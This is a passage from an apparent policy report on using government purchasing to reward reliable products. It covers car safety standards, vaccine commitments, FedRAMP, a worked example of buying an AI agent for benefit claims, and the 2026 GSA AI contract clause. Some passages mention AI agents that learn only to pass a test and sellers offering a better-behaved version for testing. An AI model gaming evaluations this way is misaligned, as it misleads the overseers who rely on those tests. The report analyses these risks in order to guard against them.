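The steering column shows how such a standard worked. In older cars it was a rigid pole with a narrow hub, which hit the driver's chest in a frontal crash. According to *An Evaluation of Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (Kahane, 1981), manufacturers had developed columns that collapsed at a controlled rate, and GSA set criteria for testing them. When regulators later rewrote GSA's standard for all cars, they limited the force on the chest to 2,500 pounds when a body struck the column at 15 miles per hour.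 Any design that passed the test was acceptable, and both the buyer and the seller could run it.

Private cars followed quickly. Skeels (1966) reported in *The General Motors Energy-Absorbing Steering Column* that General Motors made the new column standard on all its 1967 cars and that several competitors' cars had it too. The first safety standards for all new cars came into force on 1 January 1968. *An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements* (Bunch and Kubacki, 1978) lists 22 of these standards for passenger cars, 16 of which came wholly or partly from GSA's purchasing standards.

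It is harder to say how much of this the purchasing rules caused. Manufacturers had spent more than eight years developing the collapsible column, mostly at General Motors. Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* came out in November 1965, and by the time President Johnson signed the general safety law in September 1966, carmakers had seen regulation coming for months. The purchasing rules probably got a nearly finished product into ordinary cars sooner and gave regulators a text to copy.

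In a 1976 study of crashes in North Carolina and New York, GAO found 15–25% fewer deaths and serious injuries in 1966–68 car models than in earlier ones, and 25–30% fewer in 1969 and 1970 models. It estimated, with many caveats, that the safety changes had saved about 28,000 lives by 1974. State laws account for some of the improvement, since about 30 states required front seat belts by the 1966 model year. Kahane later used national crash data to isolate the effect of the steering-column standards and concluded that they had reduced drivers' deaths and serious injuries in frontal crashes.

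#### What the standards cost

GSA could not legally pay more than $1,500 wholesale for a sedan. Walberg (1968) reported in *Automotive Fleet* that by early 1968 it was short of bids and was considering compact cars, possibly including foreign ones for the first time. Safety equipment was only one reason for the shortage, because car prices were rising generally. Still, a buyer that asks for more without raising its budget should expect fewer sellers.

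Once the general law covered all cars, GSA's standards also stopped requiring more than the law did. In 1970 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) urged GSA to set higher standards for government vehicles again. The board wanted grades and labels to credit cars that exceeded the minimum.

Carmakers complained more about deadlines than about the rules themselves. According to Bunch and Kubacki, they saw the least value in standards that officials wrote hastily, with little research or industry involvement. The ratings came from a retired official of the manufacturers' association, so they reflect the industry's interests. The purchasing rules of 1965 avoided both problems because they drew on technology that already worked and gave sellers 15 months' notice. Fifteen months is a long time in AI, which is another reason why a standard for agents should set a maximum failure rate and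 leave the method to the seller.

The government tried purchasing again in the mid-1980s, when it ordered about 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver's airbags. Airbags became common in private cars within a decade, but it is hard to tell how much the purchase contributed, because in 1984 the transport department had also told carmakers to phase in automatic restraints, meaning airbags or belts that fasten themselves.

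### Paying only for a product that meets a specification

The car standards applied to products that manufacturers could already make. An advance market commitment is a form of the advance purchase described earlier, in which the buyer publishes a specification and price for a product that is not yet available.

The main example is the pneumococcal vaccine, which protects children against a common cause of pneumonia. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buying it for poorer countries. To qualify, a vaccine had to protect against the strains common in those countries and pass the World Health Organization's checks on quality and safety. Manufacturers received about $7 a dose for roughly the first fifth of the doses they agreed to supply, and no more than $3.50 for the rest. Countries also had to request the vaccine, so manufacturers could not earn the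 money with a product that no country wanted.

Vaccines from GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer qualified in 2010, and the first children in the programme received them that year. A manufacturer gains a lot by being first, because the higher price applies only to the early doses, but it earns nothing if it skips the trials.

The case doesn't show that a commitment can create a new product, because both companies had largely developed their vaccines before it began. A third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, took about ten years to qualify, so the high bar left buyers with two suppliers until then. Agents also lack an outside judge as experienced as vaccine regulators, because tests for agents are only a few years old. A commitment with a poor test would pay early sellers well for agents that had only learned to pass it.

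### Security certification before sale

FedRAMP, which the US government began in 2011, is the closest precedent in software. A company that wants to sell cloud services to federal agencies has to meet a published list of security controls, more than 300 for moderately sensitive data. An accredited outside assessor tests the controls. After approval, the seller scans its systems for weaknesses and reports the results every month. Other agencies can reuse the approval instead of repeating the work.

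Monthly reporting is the most useful part for anyone buying agents, because it covers what happens after the sale. The effect on security is hard to measure. Approved and unapproved services hold different data and attract different attackers, so a simple comparison of breaches would mislead. A certificate describes the seller's controls, and a service with excellent controls can still give wrong answers.

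FedRAMP approval has often taken a year or more and cost sellers from hundreds of thousands of dollars to millions. A large cloud company can spread that cost over many contracts, but a start-up with one interested agency may never recover it. Some sellers responded by running a separate government version, which got new features later than the commercial one. In 2025 FedRAMP began testing a quicker route that relies more on automated checks.

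Certifying agents would raise the same problem more acutely. An agent's certificate has to lapse when the seller changes the model, but if each new approval takes a year, the approved agent will always be out of date.

### Staged purchase

A buyer can also divide a purchase into stages and decide at the end of each whether to continue. Most of the evidence comes from cases already described, such as the Chinese bus company that tested a prototype before its second order, and the leading companies that hold back most of a project's money until a basic version works. Careful buyers may be more likely to buy in stages, so these cases can't show how much the stages themselves helped.

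The logic is still sound, provided the office decides in advance what would make it end the contract. Suppose clerks check every decision an agent makes on its first 1,000 claims, and the office will end the contract if they find six or more serious errors. An agent that makes serious errors on 1% of claims has about a 93% chance of failing this check, compared with about 2% for an agent with an error rate of 0.2%.

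If the contract doesn't set a numerical threshold for ending it, the office will always have a reason to continue. It has trained its staff, the seller promises that the next version will fix the problem, and the manager who chose the agent would rather not admit a mistake. Leaving also has to be practical, which again requires portable records and enough clerks to take over the claims.

### Liability, insurance and audit

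A contract can make the seller pay for the harm its agent does. In the earlier worked example, having to cover about 68% of the harm gave the seller a reason to test, but a small company may not have the money to pay that share.

Compulsory insurance fixes part of this, because an insurer can pay when the seller can't. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require the leading AI companies to carry explicit cover for AI-related risks when they sell to the state. Some insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary policies, so without explicit cover an office might discover the exclusion only after a failure.

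Insurance can also weaken the seller's reason to be careful, as the compensation funds in China's plans might. Sellers still have a reason to be careful if a bad record raises their premiums, or if the insurer requires tests before offering cover. Insurers need a history of losses to set such premiums, and little exists for agents. A public register of failures would help both insurers and buyers.

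An independent audit suits questions an office can't answer from its own claims, such as whether the seller hid bad test results or how it protects claimants' data. However, the company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues call for disclosure of auditors' financial ties to AI companies, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between the two sides. They also propose a non-profit body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one that oversees company accounts in the United States.

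One proposal is to build audits into public purchasing, with stricter requirements in fields such as health and defence. An audit's findings would lapse automatically once their key assumptions no longer held, which would keep a certificate from outliving the product. But the proposal is based on experience in other industries, and nobody has yet shown that an audit requirement makes agents more reliable.

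### Buying an agent for benefit claims

The strongest conditions a disability benefits office can set are a test that every bid must pass and payment that depends on correct decisions. The numbers below are invented, but the office could replace them with its own.

#### The test

The test should use the office's own closed claims, chosen at random, which the seller has never seen. Clerks make mistakes, so the original decisions can't serve as the answer key. Two experienced clerks should decide each claim again without seeing the original decision or each other's, and a third should settle disagreements. Comparing the new decisions with the originals also shows how often the office made mistakes, which gives it a human baseline for the agent.

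During the test, the agent should have the same tools and permissions it will have at work, but it should use a copy of the office's records so that it can't affect real payments. The office should also run each claim several times to check the agent's consistency, which takes little extra work because the right answers stay the same.

Suppose clerks make a serious error, such as wrongly refusing a claim, about 1% of the time, and the office wants 95% confidence that the agent does better. As calculated earlier, the shortest test that could show this is about 300 claims with no serious errors. The table compares that test with a longer one, with each claim run once.

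| Test | Serious errors allowed | Chance that an agent with a 1% error rate passes | Chance that an agent with a 0.2% error rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 claims | 0 | 5% | 55% |
| 775 claims | 3 | 5% | 93% |

Both tests reject the weaker agent equally often, but the short one also rejects a very good agent nearly half the time. A seller that has spent heavily on reliability therefore has little reason to take the short test. The longer test requires 1,550 decisions, which would take four clerks about ten weeks at an hour per decision.

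The agent that passes should then go through a supervised stage like the one described above, because new claims can differ from old ones. A change in the benefit rules, for example, would make the old answers wrong.

#### Who pays for errors

Once clerks stop checking every decision the agent makes, the office can recheck a random sample. Suppose a wrong refusal does $600 of harm and the office rechecks 2% of decisions. If the seller paid only $600 for each wrong refusal found, it would bear 2% of the harm on average. To make the seller's average cost equal the full harm, the office should charge $600 ÷ 0.02 = $30,000 for each one it finds.

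An agent that wrongly refuses 1% of claims would make 1,000 such errors a year. About 20 would appear in the sample, and the seller would owe $600,000 of the $1 million it earned. At an error rate of 0.2%, the seller would owe about $120,000. It would therefore keep $480,000 more a year with the better agent, which is a strong reason to spend money on testing.

Claimants shouldn't have to be in the sample to have a wrong refusal corrected. When clerks find one, the office should look for similar claims, reopen them and pay what it owes with the money from the seller. The office should count wrong approvals too, or the seller could avoid most charges by approving everyone. It should also limit how many claims the agent may pass back to clerks at no cost to the seller.

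#### The price in speed and competition

Under this plan, the agent would probably spend six months or more in preparation, testing and supervised work before deciding claims alone. Claimants in the backlog would wait longer as a result. The office can shorten their wait by letting the agent do low-risk work, such as sorting documents, during the test.

Retesting updated agents is a continuing expense. An office that repeated the full test for a new model every month would have to prepare 9,300 claims a year, far more than most could manage. It could accept new models only twice a year, with exceptions for urgent security fixes, but then it might keep using an agent with known faults after the seller had fixed them for everyone else. A central agency could spread the expense over many offices if their rules are similar.

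Small sellers would find the error charges hard to bear. Even with an error rate of 0.2%, a seller would by chance be billed $240,000 or more about one year in twenty. The office could sample more claims and charge less for each error, which would make the bills steadier but take more of its clerks' time. The state could also pay for the test, so that a small company with a good agent can afford to bid. If only one agent passes, the office should still expect to pay a high price for it and will need a plan in case that agent fails a retest.

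## Do the conditions in today's government AI contracts reward reliability?

US federal contracts now give a benefits office much of the access it would need to test an AI agent on the benefit claims it handles, but they don't require the test or tie the seller's pay to the result. These terms come from a General Services Administration (GSA) clause for contracts in which the government buys a large language model or a product built on one. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a class deviation, which is an agency's departure from the usual purchasing rules for a category of contracts. GSA still plans a formal rulemaking with public comment.

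The GSA's AI contract clause covers agentic systems, chatbots and office software in which a language model is a material feature, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). It doesn't cover tools that a contractor uses only internally.

### What sellers must disclose

The clause tightly limits how sellers can use government data. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), barred them from using it to train or improve their models. When a contract ends, the final clause also requires the seller to delete any model weights it fine-tuned for the government, according to Zava's *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026), a blog post about what private buyers could copy from GSA.

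These rules protect claimants' privacy but, like GSA's terms for USAi, make it harder for sellers to learn from how their products are used. When a clerk corrects a wrongly refused claim, the correction contains government data. Under the March draft, the seller could have used it to perform that contract but would have needed written permission to use it to improve the product for anyone else. A fault that one office found could therefore persist in others.

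For agents, the seller must provide a summary of the steps the system took, the sources it retrieved and any human access to the data. The office can get this through a documented programming interface. Zava quotes the clause as stating that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". It would still show a benefits office that an agent had refused a claim without opening a doctor's letter. But the duty covers only steps that the system performs and records, so a seller whose agent records less has to provide less.

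The March draft gave sellers 72 hours to report a confirmed or suspected incident. It took its definition of an incident from a federal information-security law, which covers threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information and breaches of security rules. That definition would clearly cover an agent that leaked medical records, but probably not one that misread a thousand medical letters. According to Wiley, the final clause also gives the seller 72 hours to notify the contracting officer of a material violation of the clause. But an agent can make many mistakes without its seller violating the clause.

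### Notice of changes

Sellers must tell the government within seven days of identifying a change that materially degrades an AI system's performance or truthfulness, or weakens its safeguards. The notice must describe how the seller evaluated the change and what problems it found. This is more than most subscribers get, but the notice can arrive after the change has taken effect.

Suppose an office uses an agent to decide 100,000 claims a year, and an update raises the rate of serious errors from 0.2% to 1%. In seven days, the agent will decide about 1,900 claims and make about 15 more serious errors than it would have without the update. The seven days also start only when the seller identifies the change. The rule therefore puts the lightest burden on sellers that don't test their updates, because they may never identify a change.

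The clause handles planned replacements better. Before retiring a model, a seller must use reasonable efforts to let the government try the successor alongside the old model for at least 30 days, or 15 days for a minor version. This would let an office run both models on the same claims and refuse the successor if it does worse.

The office would need to have the claims ready beforehand, though, because preparing the 775-claim test in the earlier example would take four clerks about ten weeks. That is longer than even the 61 days' notice that Anthropic gave developers before retiring one of its models on 30 November 2026. Zava likewise argues that an evaluation window is of little use to a buyer without its own tests.

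A seller that builds its agent on another company's model may not control the timetable. If so, it must pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide access to the successor when it becomes available.

### A right to test without a pass mark

The clause lets the government run its own automated tests on the version of the system its employees use. Otherwise, a seller could offer a separate, better-behaved version for testing. The March draft also treated the government's test questions as government data, which the government didn't have to disclose and sellers couldn't train on. These terms make it harder for developers to prepare for the test instead of the job.

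But the clause doesn't set a maximum error rate or say when an agency must test. It requires a seller to use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure its model to prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty, as Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. An agent that wrongly refuses 1% of claims and one that wrongly refuses 0.2% could both meet that condition. An effort standard is also hard to enforce, because the agency has to show that the seller was careless, which a wrong answer alone doesn't prove.

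GSA has a reason to leave an error rate out of the clause, which covers everything from a chatbot that summarises emails to an agent that handles benefit claims. No single rate would suit them all. An agency can set its own rate when it places an order, but one in a hurry might not, and the clause doesn't require it to explain why.

### What changed between drafts

GSA published the first draft on 6 March 2026 and planned to add the clause to its government-wide contracts that spring. After companies asked for more time, it extended the comment period to 3 April and postponed the clause, according to Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). It published a second draft in June and the final text at the end of September. The table compares the first draft with the final clause.

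| Subject | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | Commercial efforts to follow "unbiased AI principles", including no bias towards "ideological dogmas" | Reasonable efforts to be accurate and objective |
| Government tests | Seller must provide tools for running them | Seller must make best efforts to provide them |
| Agent's steps | Summary of steps, with reasons for switching between models and links to sources | Summary of the steps that the system records |
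| Cost of removing the system after a breach | Seller pays reasonable costs if it broke the neutrality principles | Seller pays no more than 25% of the order's value |
| Suspension | Until the seller fixes the problem | At any time |
| Notice of harmful changes | Seven days after the seller identifies them | The same |

GSA strengthened the right to suspend a system but softened the provisions on testing, agents' steps and liability. Much of the debate was about the neutrality rules, which have little to do with whether an agent processes claims correctly. These rules come from a July 2025 executive order, which also told agencies to make sellers who broke the rules pay for decommissioning. The only financial penalty in the March draft was therefore for political bias or untruthfulness, and it did not cover harm from an agent's mistakes.

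The 25% cap, which applies when the government ends a contract for cause, would limit decommissioning costs on a $1 million order to $250,000. This money pays for removing the system, not for compensating a claimant who missed the rent. The standard federal terms for commercial products also generally exempt sellers from consequential damages caused by defects in accepted products, unless an express warranty provides otherwise. In the earlier example, testing became worthwhile only when the seller bore about 68% of the harm, and these terms leave it with much less unless the agency negotiates more.

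### What sellers and critics wanted

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes objections mainly about responsibility, open models and neutrality. Palantir, a data-analysis company that sells access to other firms' models, asked GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing that a platform provider can't answer for the behaviour of models it doesn't control. Nvidia objected from the model developer's side. The June draft passed obligations down the supply chain to model developers, and *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) points out that these developers might not be parties to the contract. A company that publishes a free model also never receives the government data it would have to safeguard.

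The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents firms that sell commercial products to the government, told GSA that contractors often can't make an AI company disclose as much about a system's intermediate steps as the draft required. For agents, this is the most important point raised. The PSC (2026), a council of government contractors, welcomed several revisions in the June draft but asked for a phased start and lighter compliance burdens.

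GSA accepted part of this argument. The final clause passes obligations only to subcontractors that handle government data, and a seller must make "best efforts" to vet them. Sellers are right that a penalty does little good if it falls on a firm that can't fix the fault. But if an office buys its agent from a reseller and the AI company has no obligations, no one who can improve the model has a contractual reason to do so. The office could avoid this by buying directly from the AI company, or only from resellers that have testing and notice rights from it.

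Civil liberties groups worried more about political pressure on sellers. The final clause still allows the government to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said this phrase could mean very different things to different people (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final version left less room for political misuse than the drafts. Tillipman, the procurement specialist, welcomed the removal of most of the neutrality language, which she considered technically and contractually unworkable.

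Testing for ideology could also make AI models somewhat less reliable. Holmstrom and Milgrom's economic model suggests that if agencies regularly test AI models for political content and rarely test them on benefit claims, sellers will put more effort into political content.

### The White House memoranda

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. The duty to test comes from M-25-21, which covers how agencies use AI. Before an agency uses "high-impact" AI, it must test the system and assess its likely effects. It must then monitor the system, train the people who oversee it and give those affected a way to appeal. If a system doesn't meet these conditions, the agency must stop using it, although its chief AI officer can grant a waiver.

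An agent whose output is the main basis for refusing someone a government benefit would normally count as high-impact. An agent that only drafts letters might not, and if the office later gives it more permissions, this leaves the same gap as China's two tiers.

M-25-21 comes closer than GSA's clause to the test a benefits office needs. But the duty to test falls on the agency, which also chooses what to test and what result is good enough. An office under pressure to launch can set a low standard. The duty also doesn't affect what the seller earns unless the office writes the test into the contract.

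The companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, encourages agencies to use performance-based contracts, avoid dependence on one seller and require notice before a seller adds new AI features. It exempts common commercial products with built-in AI, such as word processors. GSA's final clause fills some of that gap by covering office software whose language model is a material feature. The two memoranda and the clause are reasonably compatible, but an agency has to combine them itself.

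### European clauses and an engineering standard

The EU offers public bodies model clauses for buying AI, which a group of procurement specialists updated in March 2025 with the European Commission's support. The clauses grew out of the city of Amsterdam's contract terms. One version is for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. A lighter version is for other systems. Both are voluntary.

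The high-risk version turns the Act's requirements into promises from the seller. The system must record its operation automatically, and people must be able to oversee and interrupt it. It must also reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, with the details in an annex to the contract. The annex makes this version more useful for reliability than GSA's "reasonable efforts", because an office that writes "no more than 0.5% wrong refusals" there has a specific limit to enforce. The model clauses don't supply the figure, so an office gains little if it copies them without carefully filling in the annex.

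The European clauses also leave the terms that would most affect a seller's earnings (payment, acceptance and liability) to the rest of the contract. This makes the clauses easier to attach to contracts in different countries, but a seller could miss the promised accuracy and still collect its full fee unless the office's lawyers made the fee depend on accuracy.

IEEE 3119-2025, a voluntary standard from the engineers' association IEEE, sets out a process for buying high-risk AI, from defining the problem and evaluating the seller and its product to negotiating the contract and monitoring the system. This could help an office that has never bought an agent, because the office has to decide what problem it is solving before it sees any demonstrations. The standard doesn't set a pass mark, so an office can follow each step and still buy an agent that makes too many mistakes.

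### How cities buy AI in practice

Good contract clauses have no effect on purchases made without a negotiated contract. Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed fewer than twenty employees of seven US cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025) and found that cities often acquire AI outside the conventional purchasing process. Cities' older routines determine which purchases get reviewed and by whom, mostly based on price and type of contract.

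An agent's price is a poor guide to its risk. A city might hold a full competition for $2 million of office furniture but let a department sign up without one for a cheap or free agent that can change residents' records. AI companies have offered governments very low opening prices, which makes this more likely.

The interviews can't show how common such purchases are, since the sample is small and covers only seven cities. But they do explain why a strong clause may have less effect than its text suggests. A city could respond by requiring a review of any tool that can change records or affect someone's rights, whatever the tool's price.

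When a review does take place, much of the information comes from the seller. The GovAI Coalition, a group of mostly local US governments that San José helped to start in 2023, publishes a standard form on which sellers describe their products' training data, performance and limitations. A common form saves small cities from writing their own questions and makes the answers easier to compare. But a seller that has tested thoroughly may have more faults to report than one that has hardly tested, so a city that marks sellers down for the faults they disclose could reward those that test less.

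GSA's March draft had a similar weakness, because it asked for existing commercial documentation of a system's limitations and performance. An office can make self-reports more useful by checking one of the seller's figures on claims the office has already closed. A seller that expects such a check has less reason to exaggerate, even if the office can't verify the other figures.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

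Sometimes the seller wants to limit how the government uses its product and the government objects. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that AI companies let it use their models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic, which held one of the department's four AI agreements, refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of people in the United States or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement.

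Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his reasons in a public statement on 26 February. He argued that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to combine scattered, legally available data into a detailed picture of someone's life. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly because he considered today's models too unreliable to run them, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve reliability.

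Pentagon officials answered that they had no plans for either use, and that the law and the department's own policies already set limits. They objected to a private company having a say in military operations. They were also concerned that a commander can't rely on a tool if its supplier might dispute a use in the middle of a mission.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could expose the armed forces to sabotage or spying. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and said the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

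GSA's March draft appeared a week later, and Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) places it in the context of this "very public breakup". The draft would have given agencies a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". It would also have barred the system from refusing a request because of the seller's own discretionary policies, although the seller would not have had to retrain its model. GSA narrowed the licence in its June draft, a change the PSC welcomed.

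In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's order and the Pentagon's designation, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under another law while it considered the case. GSA has since expanded its government-wide agreement with Anthropic, so the company is again selling through the agency that handles much of the government's civilian purchasing, though the agreement doesn't settle what the armed forces may demand.

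The dispute matters for reliability because a seller often knows its product's weaknesses better than the buyer does. For example, a company's warning that its agent shouldn't refuse disability claims without human review is useful to a benefits office. Under the March draft, the government might have treated that limit as a discretionary policy and overridden it. Sellers that expect to lose contracts over such warnings have a reason not to give them.

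The government's side has merit too, because a seller could use "not reliable enough" as cover for a political objection, and elected officials are more accountable to the public than a company's managers are. One compromise would let the seller set a limit for reliability reasons and let the government lift it after an independent test. The office would then learn whether the warning was justified, and the seller would not have a permanent veto.

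### The missing link to payment

The table compares the main documents with the conditions supported by contract theory and experience in other industries. All the documents leave it to individual agencies to tie the seller's pay to the AI agent's results.

| Condition | GSA clause | OMB memoranda | EU high-risk clauses | IEEE 3119-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test before payment | No; the government may test at any time | Test required before high-impact use, but not before payment | Accuracy level in an annex; acceptance left to the main contract | Buyer evaluates the product and sets its own pass mark |
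| Pay for performance | No | Encouraged | Left to the main contract | Left to the buyer |
| Liability | Cost of removing the system, up to 25% of the order | Left to the contract | Left to the main contract | Left to negotiation |
| Access to logs | Summary of the steps the system records | Agency must monitor high-impact AI; log access left to the contract | System must record its operation automatically | Buyer monitors the contract; log access left to negotiation |
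| Right to stop | Suspension at any time | Agency must stop high-impact AI that breaks the rules, unless it has a waiver | People must be able to interrupt the system | Left to negotiation |
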